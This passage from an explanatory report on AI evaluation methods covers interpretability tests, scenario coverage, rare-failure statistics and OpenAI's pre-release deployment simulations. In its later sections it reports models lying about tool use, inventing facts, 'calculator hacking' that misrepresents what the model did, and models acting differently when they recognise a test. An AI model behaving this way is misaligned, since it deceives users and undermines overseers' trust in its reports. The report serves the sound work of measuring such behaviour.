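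When the team built circuits by setting the rest of the network to 0, the circuits met this standard in 38.0% to 58.0% of cases. When it used averages instead, they met it in 33.3% to 63.3%. Averages did worse than zeros on two datasets and better on the other two, so neither is a safe default. Certified circuits always met the standard, but each took from about 3 minutes to 90 minutes to produce. The toy circuit would fail the standard badly if the region were the whole input range, because h<sub>2</sub> could then take any value from 0 to 1 and change the output by as much as 1.

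Even an exact match can leave more than one explanation standing. In a small example that Hadad and colleagues use to discuss circuit size, a network combines six components by exclusive-or, written ⊕, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The whole network computes x<sub>2</sub>, and its first four components are

v<sub>1</sub> = x<sub>2</sub>, v<sub>2</sub> = x<sub>1</sub>, v<sub>3</sub> = x<sub>1</sub>, v<sub>4</sub> = x<sub>1</sub> ⊕ x<sub>2</sub>.

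In the circuit {v<sub>1</sub>, v<sub>2</sub>, v<sub>3</sub>}, v<sub>1</sub> alone would be enough, because v<sub>2</sub> and v<sub>3</sub> cancel each other out. The circuit still looks as small as possible, because removing any one component breaks it. The authors prove that their step-by-step removal avoids this problem if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, and they give conditions under which their guarantees have that property.

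But the pair {v<sub>2</sub>, v<sub>4</sub>} is also exact, both of its components are necessary, and it shares neither with {v<sub>1</sub>}. A verifier would certify both circuits, although in one the network reads x<sub>2</sub> directly and in the other it computes x<sub>2</sub> from two other quantities.

### Sparse autoencoders and replacement models

Certification depends on verifiers that can handle the network, so for now it is out of reach for large language models. Single neurons are also poor building blocks there, since one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small additional network that rewrites a hidden state h, the list of numbers inside the model at one point in its computation, as a sum of a few learned directions:

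h = a<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + … + e,

where most of the coefficients a<sub>i</sub> are 0 and e is whatever the sum fails to reproduce. Each direction d<sub>i</sub> is a candidate feature, which researchers then try to label.

One test is to replace h with the sum, which removes e, and let the rest of the model run. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), using an autoencoder with 16 million features. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation. This is a large loss, so an account based only on the features describes a noticeably weaker model. The contents of e are unknown and could include the behaviour a safety reviewer is looking for.

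Attribution graphs, the diagrams behind the Dallas example, show which features influenced which others in producing a particular answer. To draw one, researchers first make a more ambitious substitution by building a *replacement model*, in which sparse features do the work of many of the original neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) that their replacement model produced the same next word or word fragment as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts.

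To study a single prompt, they add the missing remainders back as error terms and reuse the original model's attention pattern, which determines how information moves between words. The error terms guarantee that the output matches the original model's exactly, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. Evidence has to come from interventions on the original model, like those on the Dallas prompt.

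### When a network counts as carrying out an algorithm

Researchers often want to claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm, which is a stronger claim than that certain features matter. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case in which two teams analysed the same task and produced seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but with inconsistent mechanisms. *Causal abstraction* offers a test for claims about which algorithm a network implements. On this view, a network implements an algorithm if changing a step inside the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) also describes the goal of sparse autoencoders in these terms.

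A plausible algorithm for adding two-digit numbers adds the last digits, records whether there is a 1 to carry, and then adds the first digits and the carry. To test whether a language model uses this algorithm, a researcher can run it on 27 + 64 = 91, which involves a carry. During the run, the researcher overwrites the part of the hidden state that supposedly records the carry with the same part from a run on 18 + 11, which has none. If the model uses the algorithm, its answer should drop to 81. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

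The carry probably doesn't have its own neuron, so researchers look for an *alignment map* φ, a reversible change of coordinates that gathers the relevant information in one place. They apply φ to both hidden states, copy the chosen coordinates from one to the other, undo φ, and run the rest of the model. Distributed alignment search trains φ so that as many of these swaps as possible succeed.

Most work allows only rotations or other linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives an example where a rotation was enough. The task is to say whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. For example, the answer is "yes" if one pair is two matching shapes and the other is two matching faces. The expected algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not find these intermediate results in any set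 of neurons, but they found them after rotating the hidden state.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens when φ can be any reversible map, however complicated. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
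- No two inputs lead to the same hidden state in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that would produce it.
- The network is large enough for the steps of the algorithm to fit into its layers.

The rough reason is that if each input produces a different hidden state, the hidden state identifies the input. A sufficiently flexible φ can then compute the algorithm's intermediate step from the hidden state, store the result in one coordinate, and make each swap produce a hidden state that gives the required output. Because φ does this computation, the swaps succeed whether or not the network uses the algorithm.

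The experiments go beyond the theorem, because some of the networks could not do the task. In one task, the model must name the person who receives something. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, the model should answer "Juana". The algorithm being tested records the order of the names. When Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps on language models with random weights and 31 million to 410 million parameters, the swaps succeeded 100% of the time. With linear maps, the success rate roughly followed how well the 410-million-parameter model did the task as it trained.

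This is a serious problem for any report that gives only a high success rate, though it doesn't make causal abstraction useless. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that networks implement all these algorithms in a minimal sense, but argues that few such claims explain much. People want explanations that predict behaviour in cases they haven't observed. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces because she has learned the general procedure, she should also manage it with arrows that point up or down. A contrived map gives no reason to expect this kind of success on new cases.

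An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. When the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data, the swaps mostly failed. Testing on new inputs can therefore reveal a bad map, but how well it does so depends on which inputs are chosen. An explanation that needs such a test has also lost some of its advantage over plain evaluation.

Restricting φ to linear maps is the obvious precaution. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that it isn't enough. A simplified version of their example has two numbers in the hidden state. The first, g, is −1 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 if it is feminine, and nothing later in the model uses it. The second, n, determines the verb: "is" if n is negative and "are" if it is positive. Every subject is singular, so n is always −1. Now define new coordinates

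u = 3g + n and v = 3g − n, so that n = (u − v)/2.

A sentence about a man has u = −4 and v = −2, and a sentence about a woman has u = 2. Copying the second sentence's u into the first gives n = (2 + 2)/2 = 2, and the model writes "are". The link between gender and verb number exists only in the coordinates, although the swap seems to show that the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

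Sutter and colleagues built such links in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. One case was the carry in addition, which a published benchmark had treated as a plausible feature. In Llama 3.1 8B, their intervention changed answers as the carry algorithm predicts. But deleting both coordinates only reduced accuracy on two-digit sums from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs left it at about 99.1%. A model that relied on those coordinates to carry should have done far worse. They add that models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't rely on them. Both tests are worth running, because changing a component can change an answer even if the model doesn't need that component to produce it.

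There is still no agreed way to decide how complicated a map may be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest scoring an explanation E by

log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k measures complexity, and preferring explanations that no small change would improve. If k includes the complexity of φ, a map that does all the work should score badly. But different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently, and they list a clear definition of simplicity among the field's open problems. (They regard compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a short proof about the network, as promising.) Dropping the demand for simplicity is no solution either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is a perfectly faithful interpretation of itself, which helps nobody understand it.

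### The software around the model

Evaluators avoid these difficulties because they run the model itself. They do simplify its surroundings, including the *harness*, the software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and scoring during a test.

Suppose testers run one model on a set of long interactive puzzles, and it has to work out each puzzle's rules by trying things. With a harness that shows it only its last ten moves, the model might solve 60% of the puzzles. If the harness also lets it keep notes, the same model might solve 95%, because it no longer loses what it has learned about the rules.

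These scores are results for two different systems that contain the same model, so neither is the model's true score. Testers comparing the model with other models should give all of them the same harness. A customer whose own software lets the model keep notes learns more from the 95% score.

A harness can make a model look safer than it is by helping it too little or too much. In a test of whether a model could help with a cyberattack, a weak harness makes the model look safer than it is, because attackers can build better software. The best score across several harnesses is a lower bound on what the model can do, just as the worst loss an attack finds is a lower bound on the worst possible loss. In a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests, a harness with careful safety instructions can make it look safer than it will be without them, as Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5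 suggest.

Testers can in principle evaluate the same software that customers will use, whereas verification and circuit analysis rely on a simplified description of the system. Testing the actual software is often worth the effort, but the result applies only to the version tested, and developers may update the software at any time.

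## Choosing the situations to examine

Even testers who have the exact software customers will use can try it in only a tiny share of the situations it will encounter. *Scenario coverage* is how much of the space of relevant situations has been examined. Measuring it requires knowing the whole space, which nobody knows for most AI systems.

For the email assistant, a situation might include whether the message has an attachment, whether the recipient works for the company, whether the thread contains a secret and whether the user is in a hurry. Another team would write a different list, and neither team could prove that its list was complete. Some factors also don't have clear values. For example, a user can be more or less in a hurry.

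Even an agreed list of factors soon produces too many combinations to test, because each new yes-or-no factor doubles the number. Twenty factors give 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 combinations. At a minute each, testing them all would take about two years, and testing every combination of thirty factors would take about 2,000 years.

### Covering every pair

Testers can do much better if most failures depend on only a few factors at a time. With three factors, four tests are enough to include every combination of values for every pair:

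| Test | Attachment | Outside recipient | Secret in the thread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of "yes" and "no". Mathematicians call such a set of tests a *covering array*. These four tests would still miss an assistant that leaks only when all three answers are "yes", which is the case the company probably worries about most.

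The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. Hiess and Kampel (2025), in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, give the known formula for pairs. The minimum number of tests for k yes-or-no factors is the smallest N for which

k ≤ C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Six tests can handle up to C(5, 3) = 10 factors, and *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) prints an array of that size. Seven tests can handle 15 factors and eight can handle 35, so 20 factors need eight tests. The choice of tests matters, because eight random ones would miss about a tenth of the 760 pairs of values.

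Those eight tests cover 100% of the pairs but less than 0.001% of the full combinations, so a claim of "full coverage" means little unless the testers say what they covered.

Covering every combination of values for any three of 20 two-valued factors takes 18 tests. Hiess and Kampel were the first to prove that 17 are not enough, using a computation that ran for almost 512 days. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that the minimum is generally unknown except for pairs of two-valued factors. This hardly matters in practice, because an array with a few extra tests still covers every combination.

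The number of factors a typical failure needs matters much more. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) reported a study of the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server in which one or two conditions were enough to trigger more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. NIST found a similar pattern in other software and calls it the "interaction rule". It warns that testing pairs is not enough, but regards tests of all combinations of four to six factors as "effectively exhaustive", within reason.

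This evidence comes from ordinary software, where a factor is usually a setting or a form field. A chatbot takes free text as input, in which any word might matter, and an attack on it may need a dozen elements in the right order. The chatbot can also reply differently to the same request, so passing a test once doesn't show that a combination is safe.

### Declared domains and critical scenarios in driving

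Engineers who test automated vehicles have spent years on the problem of choosing which situations to examine. Zhang, Tao and colleagues reviewed 86 papers from 2017 to 2020 in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021). They call the number of possible driving scenarios "virtually infinite" and say that counting the miles a vehicle has driven is far from enough to judge its risk.

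Developers usually start by limiting the situations to an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the vehicle is supposed to work, such as one particular highway in Stockholm in sunny weather. They can then describe situations in this domain with a shared checklist. One widely used checklist has six layers: the road, the traffic infrastructure, temporary changes to either, moving objects, the environment, and digital information such as maps. Zhang and colleagues add a layer for the vehicle's internal state and its driver.

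Engineers write scenarios at three levels of detail. A *functional* scenario is a description in words, such as "a car cuts in ahead of us in the rain". A *logical* scenario replaces the words with ranges, such as a speed of 80 to 130 km/h and a gap of 5 to 50 metres. A *concrete* scenario picks one value from each range, such as 110 km/h and 12 metres, so that engineers can run it in a simulator or on a track. They can collect scenarios in catalogues and reuse them. Each step to a more precise description loses some coverage. The ranges omit factors that nobody thought of, such as the colour of the other car, and the concrete values leave most of each range untested.

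Most concrete scenarios are uneventful, so researchers look for *critical* ones, which could lead to harm. These often combine a condition that triggers a mistake with a situation in which the mistake is dangerous. Sudden glare may cause a camera to lose the car ahead for one frame, but the tracking software will probably fill the gap. If the glare lasts and the car ahead is very close, there may be a crash. Testing glare and short distances separately would miss this danger.

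A critical scenario can remain unknown because it combines known factors in an untried way or because it involves a factor nobody has listed. Covering arrays and automated searches help only with untried combinations. Zhang and colleagues know of no method that defines an operational design domain completely. After a crash in strange conditions, it may therefore be unclear whether the vehicle failed within its domain or had left it, and the developer would have an interest in concluding that it had left.

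General-purpose chatbots rarely have such a domain. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) propose building test scenarios from the uses that people in a particular industry have in mind. Financial experts filled in worksheets about uses such as writing credit memos and reporting suspicious transactions. A language model expanded six of these uses into 107 detailed scenarios, and people reviewed its work at each of three stages. Other testers can inspect and repeat this procedure, but it doesn't measure coverage, and the team does not claim that the six uses are exhaustive. The team also leaves open how similar two sets of scenarios must be for a fair comparison.

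### Measuring how well tests fill a space

Once engineers have a list of numerical factors, they can measure how evenly their tests fill the space. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe several measures for vehicles, aircraft and robots. The *dispersion* of a set of tests is the radius of the largest ball that contains none of them, in other words the size of the biggest gap. Because this is hard to compute with many factors, some researchers place a grid over the space and average the distance from each grid point to the nearest test. With n grid points, spacing δ, and distance d<sub>j</sub> from point j to its nearest test, the coverage is

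1 − (1/n) Σ min(d<sub>j</sub>, δ)/δ.

Suppose engineers test a car at 50 and 100 km/h. On a grid with only those two speeds, their coverage is 100%. On a grid with a point every 10 km/h from 10 to 100, the same tests cover two of the ten points, or 20%. A finer grid gives a less misleading figure but takes more work. With ten values for each factor, three factors give 1,000 grid points and ten factors give ten billion.

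*Discrepancy* is the difference between the share of tests that fall in a region and that region's share of the space. If 40% of the tests fall in a region that makes up 10% of the space, the discrepancy there is 0.3. A low maximum over all regions means the tests are evenly spread. This isn't always desirable, because engineers may have good reason to run more tests near a busy junction than on an empty road.

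Both measures need a sensible definition of distance or volume, and text has no obvious one. "Send the report" and "Don't send the report" differ by one word but call for opposite actions, while two requests with the same meaning may share no words. A distance computed from a language model's internal features might work better, but the usefulness of the coverage figure would then depend on whether those features capture what matters for safety.

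### Searching for a failure

Testers who care most about the worst case can look for it directly instead of spreading their tests evenly. Corso and colleagues call this *falsification*. For a system that keeps aircraft apart, it could go like this:

1. State the property in a form that a computer can check. For example, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time.
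2. Decide what the search may change, such as the other pilot's turns or the errors in the sensors.
3. Run a simulation and compute how close the aircraft came to breaking the rule.
4. Change the turns and errors in a way that might lower this score, and repeat until the system fails or the budget runs out.

If h and v are the horizontal and vertical distances in feet, a suitable score is the lowest value that

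max(h − 500, v − 100)

reaches during the flight. The rule is broken if the score falls below 0. Suppose the lowest value in one run comes when h is 700 and v is 80, and in another when h is 520 and v is 60. Random testing would record both runs as passes, but their scores are 200 and 20, so the search continues from the second. A slightly different turn might bring h down to 480, which gives a score of −20 and a counterexample.

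The search can get stuck at a point where every small change makes the score worse, even though a failure exists elsewhere. *Simulated annealing* reduces this risk by sometimes accepting a run with a worse score and continuing from there. Other methods build the sequence of events step by step or train a second AI system to cause failures.

Some of the failures a search finds are unrealistic. For example, a failure may occur only if the other pilot steers in a way no pilot would. To find more realistic ones, engineers can search for the most likely failure, using a model of how probable each sequence of events is. In driving simulations, they can penalise the simulated drivers for breaking traffic laws.

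Red-teaming a chatbot is also falsification, with a person or another model changing the prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a search can find failures too rare to come up in practice and can miss others by varying the wrong part of the input. Finding a failure proves that it exists but doesn't show how common it is. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the value of that result depends on how good the search was at finding failures of that kind.

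### Making rare conditions common

*Importance sampling* estimates how often failures happen by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use, then correcting for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in use, and q(x) its probability in the test. Testers draw N situations from q, weight each failure by p(x)/q(x), and divide the sum of the weights by N to estimate the failure rate.

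Suppose glare affects one drive in 1,000, and an automatic brake fails in 10% of drives with glare but in no others. The true failure rate is then one in 10,000, and a test of 1,000 ordinary drives would probably show no failures. Importance sampling would work as follows:

1. Simulate 1,000 drives with glare in half of them, so that q = 0.5 for glare instead of p = 0.001.
2. Count the failures. About 50 of the 500 drives with glare should fail.
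3. Give each failure a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The weights add up to 0.1.
4. Divide by 1,000, which gives 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

The standard error of this estimate is about 14% of its value. Testers would need more than 500,000 ordinary drives to get the same precision.

This works only if q gives every kind of failure a reasonable chance to appear. Suppose the brake also fails on flooded roads, which are as common as glare, but the testers' simulator floods only one road in 100,000. The true failure rate is now 11 in 10,000. A test of 1,000 drives has a 99% chance of including no flood, in which case it still gives an estimate of about one in 10,000. In the remaining 1% of tests, a single flood has a weight of 100 and produces a huge overestimate. The method is correct on average, but almost every test gives a figure far too low. Corso and colleagues treat very large weights as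 a warning sign, but the testers see that sign only if a flood turns up in the test.

Testers also need to know p, the probability of each situation. They can measure how often glare occurs, but nobody has a reliable probability for each request a chatbot might receive, so many evaluators prefer to sample real conversations where they can.

### What a test without failures can show

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is

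(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

A 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance. So

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, and therefore n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in 10 million uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
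| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero, but a clean test of that size can't establish this. The calculation means that any rate above the limit would have produced a clean test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

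Corso and colleagues use a more general bound, Hoeffding's inequality, which is much looser here. After 10,000 trials without a failure, it gives an upper limit of about 1.4% on the failure rate, which is 45 times as high. Testers who use it for rare failures will run far more trials than they need.

The 3/n rule depends on several assumptions, and real tests often break them:

- The trials are independent. If testers make 10,000 prompts from 100 templates, and the model treats all versions of a template alike, they really have 100 trials and a limit of about 3%.
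- The trials come from the same distribution as the situations in use. An attacker who looks for weak points will break this assumption.
- The scorer notices every failure. If it misses half of them, the limit doubles.
- The system and its failure rate stay the same. After an update, the count strictly starts again from zero.

The limit also applies only to the overall rate. If 1% of users write in Welsh, 10,000 random trials include about 100 in Welsh, so the limit for those users is about 3%.

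### Why testing can't establish ultra-high reliability

Aviation engineers sometimes need failure rates far below one in a million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement of at most one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement would run on average for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years on average for the first failure. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement, they would have to test for three times as long without seeing a failure, by the same reasoning as before.

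Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a reason for taking such extreme targets seriously. At one critical failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. They reach a similar conclusion about testing with a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an observer's prior beliefs and updates them with the test. For an observer who knows almost nothing beforehand, the probability that a program which has run for time t<sub>0</sub> without failure will run for a further time t is

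t<sub>0</sub>/(t<sub>0</sub> + t).

When t = t<sub>0</sub>, this equals one half, so 1,000 hours without failure give even odds of another 1,000. Even odds of a billion more hours would require a billion hours of observation. Strong prior beliefs would shorten the wait, but then most of the confidence would come from those beliefs rather than from the test.

Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem, because the most frequent faults tend to show up first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to failure grew about 3.7-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time grew nearly 12-fold. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to another program's failure rate, which fell from 98% per input after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend,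 engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

These results don't rule out testing for more modest targets. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work even for ultra-high reliability if a system rarely has to act and engineers can test it much faster than real time. In their example, a system that receives one input a month would take only 16 days to test. A language model answers short questions quickly, and a company can run many copies at once, so three million trials may well be feasible. But three million tasks of ten hours each would take about 3,400 years of computer time. Someone also has to check the results, and Butler and Finelli point out that this can take much longer than producing them.

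### Forecasting the worst prompts

A pass-or-fail result leaves out useful information. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request once may refuse it every time, or it may give a harmful reply once in 1,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a request gets a harmful reply its *elicitation probability*. They use it to forecast failures, even from a test that produced none.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. It is a rough guide to the worst request among n. The method has four steps:

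1. Estimate the elicitation probability r of every request in the test.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log r), which rises as r rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of requests at or above each score.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n for the larger n expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, gives conditions under which the line should be roughly straight. −log Q(n) then follows a power law, falling by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the tenth-worst has an elicitation probability of 10<sup>−6</sup> and the worst 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. If this continues, it will be about 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 requests and 1.8 for the worst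 of 100,000, which would succeed about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

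A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision, and the average error was larger, at a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies and looked for a key term, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5 (0.17 on the same scale). The forecasts also correctly predicted, in 75% of cases, whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. These results are encouraging, but they depend heavily on what counts as a harmful reply.

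The method avoids the 3/n limit by adding an assumption that the largest probabilities continue along a line fitted to ten points. A different kind of failure could break that line without warning. If training has taught a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, and no request in the test mentions an Alice, the ten highest scores will contain no trace of the problem. Jones and colleagues also assumed that requests in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, and did not study attackers who adapt to the model. Their forecasts reached at most about 1,000 times beyond the test, while developers may need to forecast billions of requests. (Another line of research tries to estimate rare outputs from a model's weights instead of from samples.)

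### Neighbourhoods and selected prompts

Verifiers also have to choose which situations to examine. A robustness proof covers only a small neighbourhood of one chosen photograph, so "for all inputs" means all inputs in that neighbourhood. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 brightness values, each from 0 to 255. A proof that allows each value to change by up to two levels covers at most 5<sup>3,072</sup> images, or about one in 10<sup>5,250</sup> of the possible images.

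That fraction exaggerates the weakness, because nearly all possible images are noise that no camera would produce. But the next real photograph will still almost certainly lie outside the neighbourhoods that the verifier has covered, so engineers have to treat the chosen photographs as a sample to conclude anything about new ones. If a verifier proves robustness around each of 1,000 randomly chosen photographs, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper limit of 0.3% on the share of photographs without that robustness. Each proof removes all doubt within its neighbourhood, but it lowers this limit only as much as one ordinary trial would.

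The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft are an exception because they have only five inputs. Engineers know every dimension of the input space, and a single proof can cover a large part of it.

Researchers usually test explanations on selected prompts, often short and similar ones because these make a mechanism easier to see. The 100 questions about cities and state capitals are reasonable evidence about other questions with the same wording, but much weaker evidence about the same questions in French or in the middle of a long conversation, where the model might use a different mechanism. Circuits that a verifier has certified avoid this problem only within the neighbourhoods it checked.

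Tests that copy part of a hidden state from one run to another have even more possible cases to cover, because each test needs two prompts. A set of 1,000 prompts gives 999,000 ordered pairs, so testing 1,000 pairs covers about 0.1% of them. An explanation may hold for pairs of similar sentences but fail when one is a question and the other a command.

A good explanation could still make it much easier to choose situations. If researchers could show that only five of the 20 factors affect whether the email assistant attaches a file, 32 tests would cover every combination that matters. But they would have to show that the other 15 factors have no effect in any of the million or so combinations, which a few dozen convenient prompts can't establish.

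## Judging whether the test setting represents the real one

A team can choose its test situations well and still run them in a setting unlike the one its customers use. Suppose the company with the email assistant has its staff write 1,000 requests and runs them on a mailbox full of invented messages. The inputs may be unrealistic, because staff write clear requests about one thing at a time, while customers paste in half a thread and ask for "the usual". The environment may be unrealistic too, because the mock mail server answers at once, while the real one sometimes times out and the assistant has to decide whether to resend the message. The assistant may also behave differently because it recognises the test, perhaps from a recipient called Jane Test.

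*Representativeness* is how closely the test setting matches the real one. Choong and colleagues suspect that unrealistic scenarios explain part of the gap between AI systems' results in the laboratory and in the field. They can cite few published cases, since practitioners mostly describe such failures at workshops. A developer with records of real use can get better evidence by forecasting how a new model will behave and then checking the forecast.

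### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI did this for ChatGPT. The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with a model that is already in use. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Let the candidate model write the next reply.
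3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Use automated graders to count the listed kinds. The resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

For example, someone may have asked the older model about a tax form, received two replies and then asked a follow-up question. The candidate model answers the follow-up with the older model's two replies still in the conversation.

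The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four successive GPT-5 models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as harassment or help with violence, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or lying about tool use. "Real use" here covers only people who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. It excludes business customers, programmers who use the model through its API, and conversations with attachments.

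The team fixed its forecasts for the newest model, GPT-5.4, before looking at the real rates, although it had improved the simulation after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

### How good the forecasts were

Developers often want to know whether a problem will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a set of hard prompts, real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 comparable cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 12 times (92%) and the hard prompts seven times (54%).

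Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to the hard prompts on that subject, so those prompts showed no direction of change. Without those three cases, the simulation is right in nine out of ten and the hard prompts in seven out of ten. With smaller changes included, the simulation is right in 20 out of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16. The simulation still does better, but with only 13 cases the difference is less certain than the headline percentages suggest.

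The forecasts also correlated with the observed rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will correlate well. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts correlate with the observed rates at about 0.88, and the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, do so at about 0.87.

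"The same rate as before" is therefore a serious competitor. To compare the two, Williams and colleagues gave each forecast a loss of

−[θ ln p + (1 − θ) ln(1 − p)],

where p is the forecast rate and θ the observed one. The loss is smallest when p equals θ. The simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average loss was slightly higher. The team had registered in advance the hypothesis that the simulation would win, and found no support for it (p = 0.66). A second registered test favoured the simulation over the hard prompts (p = 0.047), but the team doesn't count this as confirmation, because it had corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

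A few kinds of misbehaviour largely decide the average. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The simulation forecast the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, but it lost that advantage by forecasting a large fall in invented facts that did not happen. Its worst error was on *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The extra loss from this behaviour alone is almost as large as the simulation's total deficit.

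Calculator hacking is also the method's best success. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team later found it by searching simulated GPT-5.1 replies for new problems. A developer using the method at the time would have known about it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

The simulation beat the "same as before" forecast for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Nobody knows in advance which rates will change, so a developer can't use the simulation only where it does well. But a developer would probably accept some extra error in exchange for warnings of new problems, which a forecast of no change can never provide.

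### Splitting the error

A wrong forecast could come from the wrong inputs or from the wrong environment. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversation openings. Write r(5.4→5.2) for its simulated rate of misbehaviour on openings from GPT-5.2, r(5.4→5.4) for its simulated rate on openings from its own real conversations, and r(5.4) for the rate in real use. Then

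r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The left side is the forecast's error. The first bracket measures the effect of the inputs, since only the openings differ. The second measures the effect of the environment, because the openings come from the same source and only the surrounding software differs. The two effects can cancel, making the forecast right by luck, for example if old openings double a rate and the simulated environment halves it.

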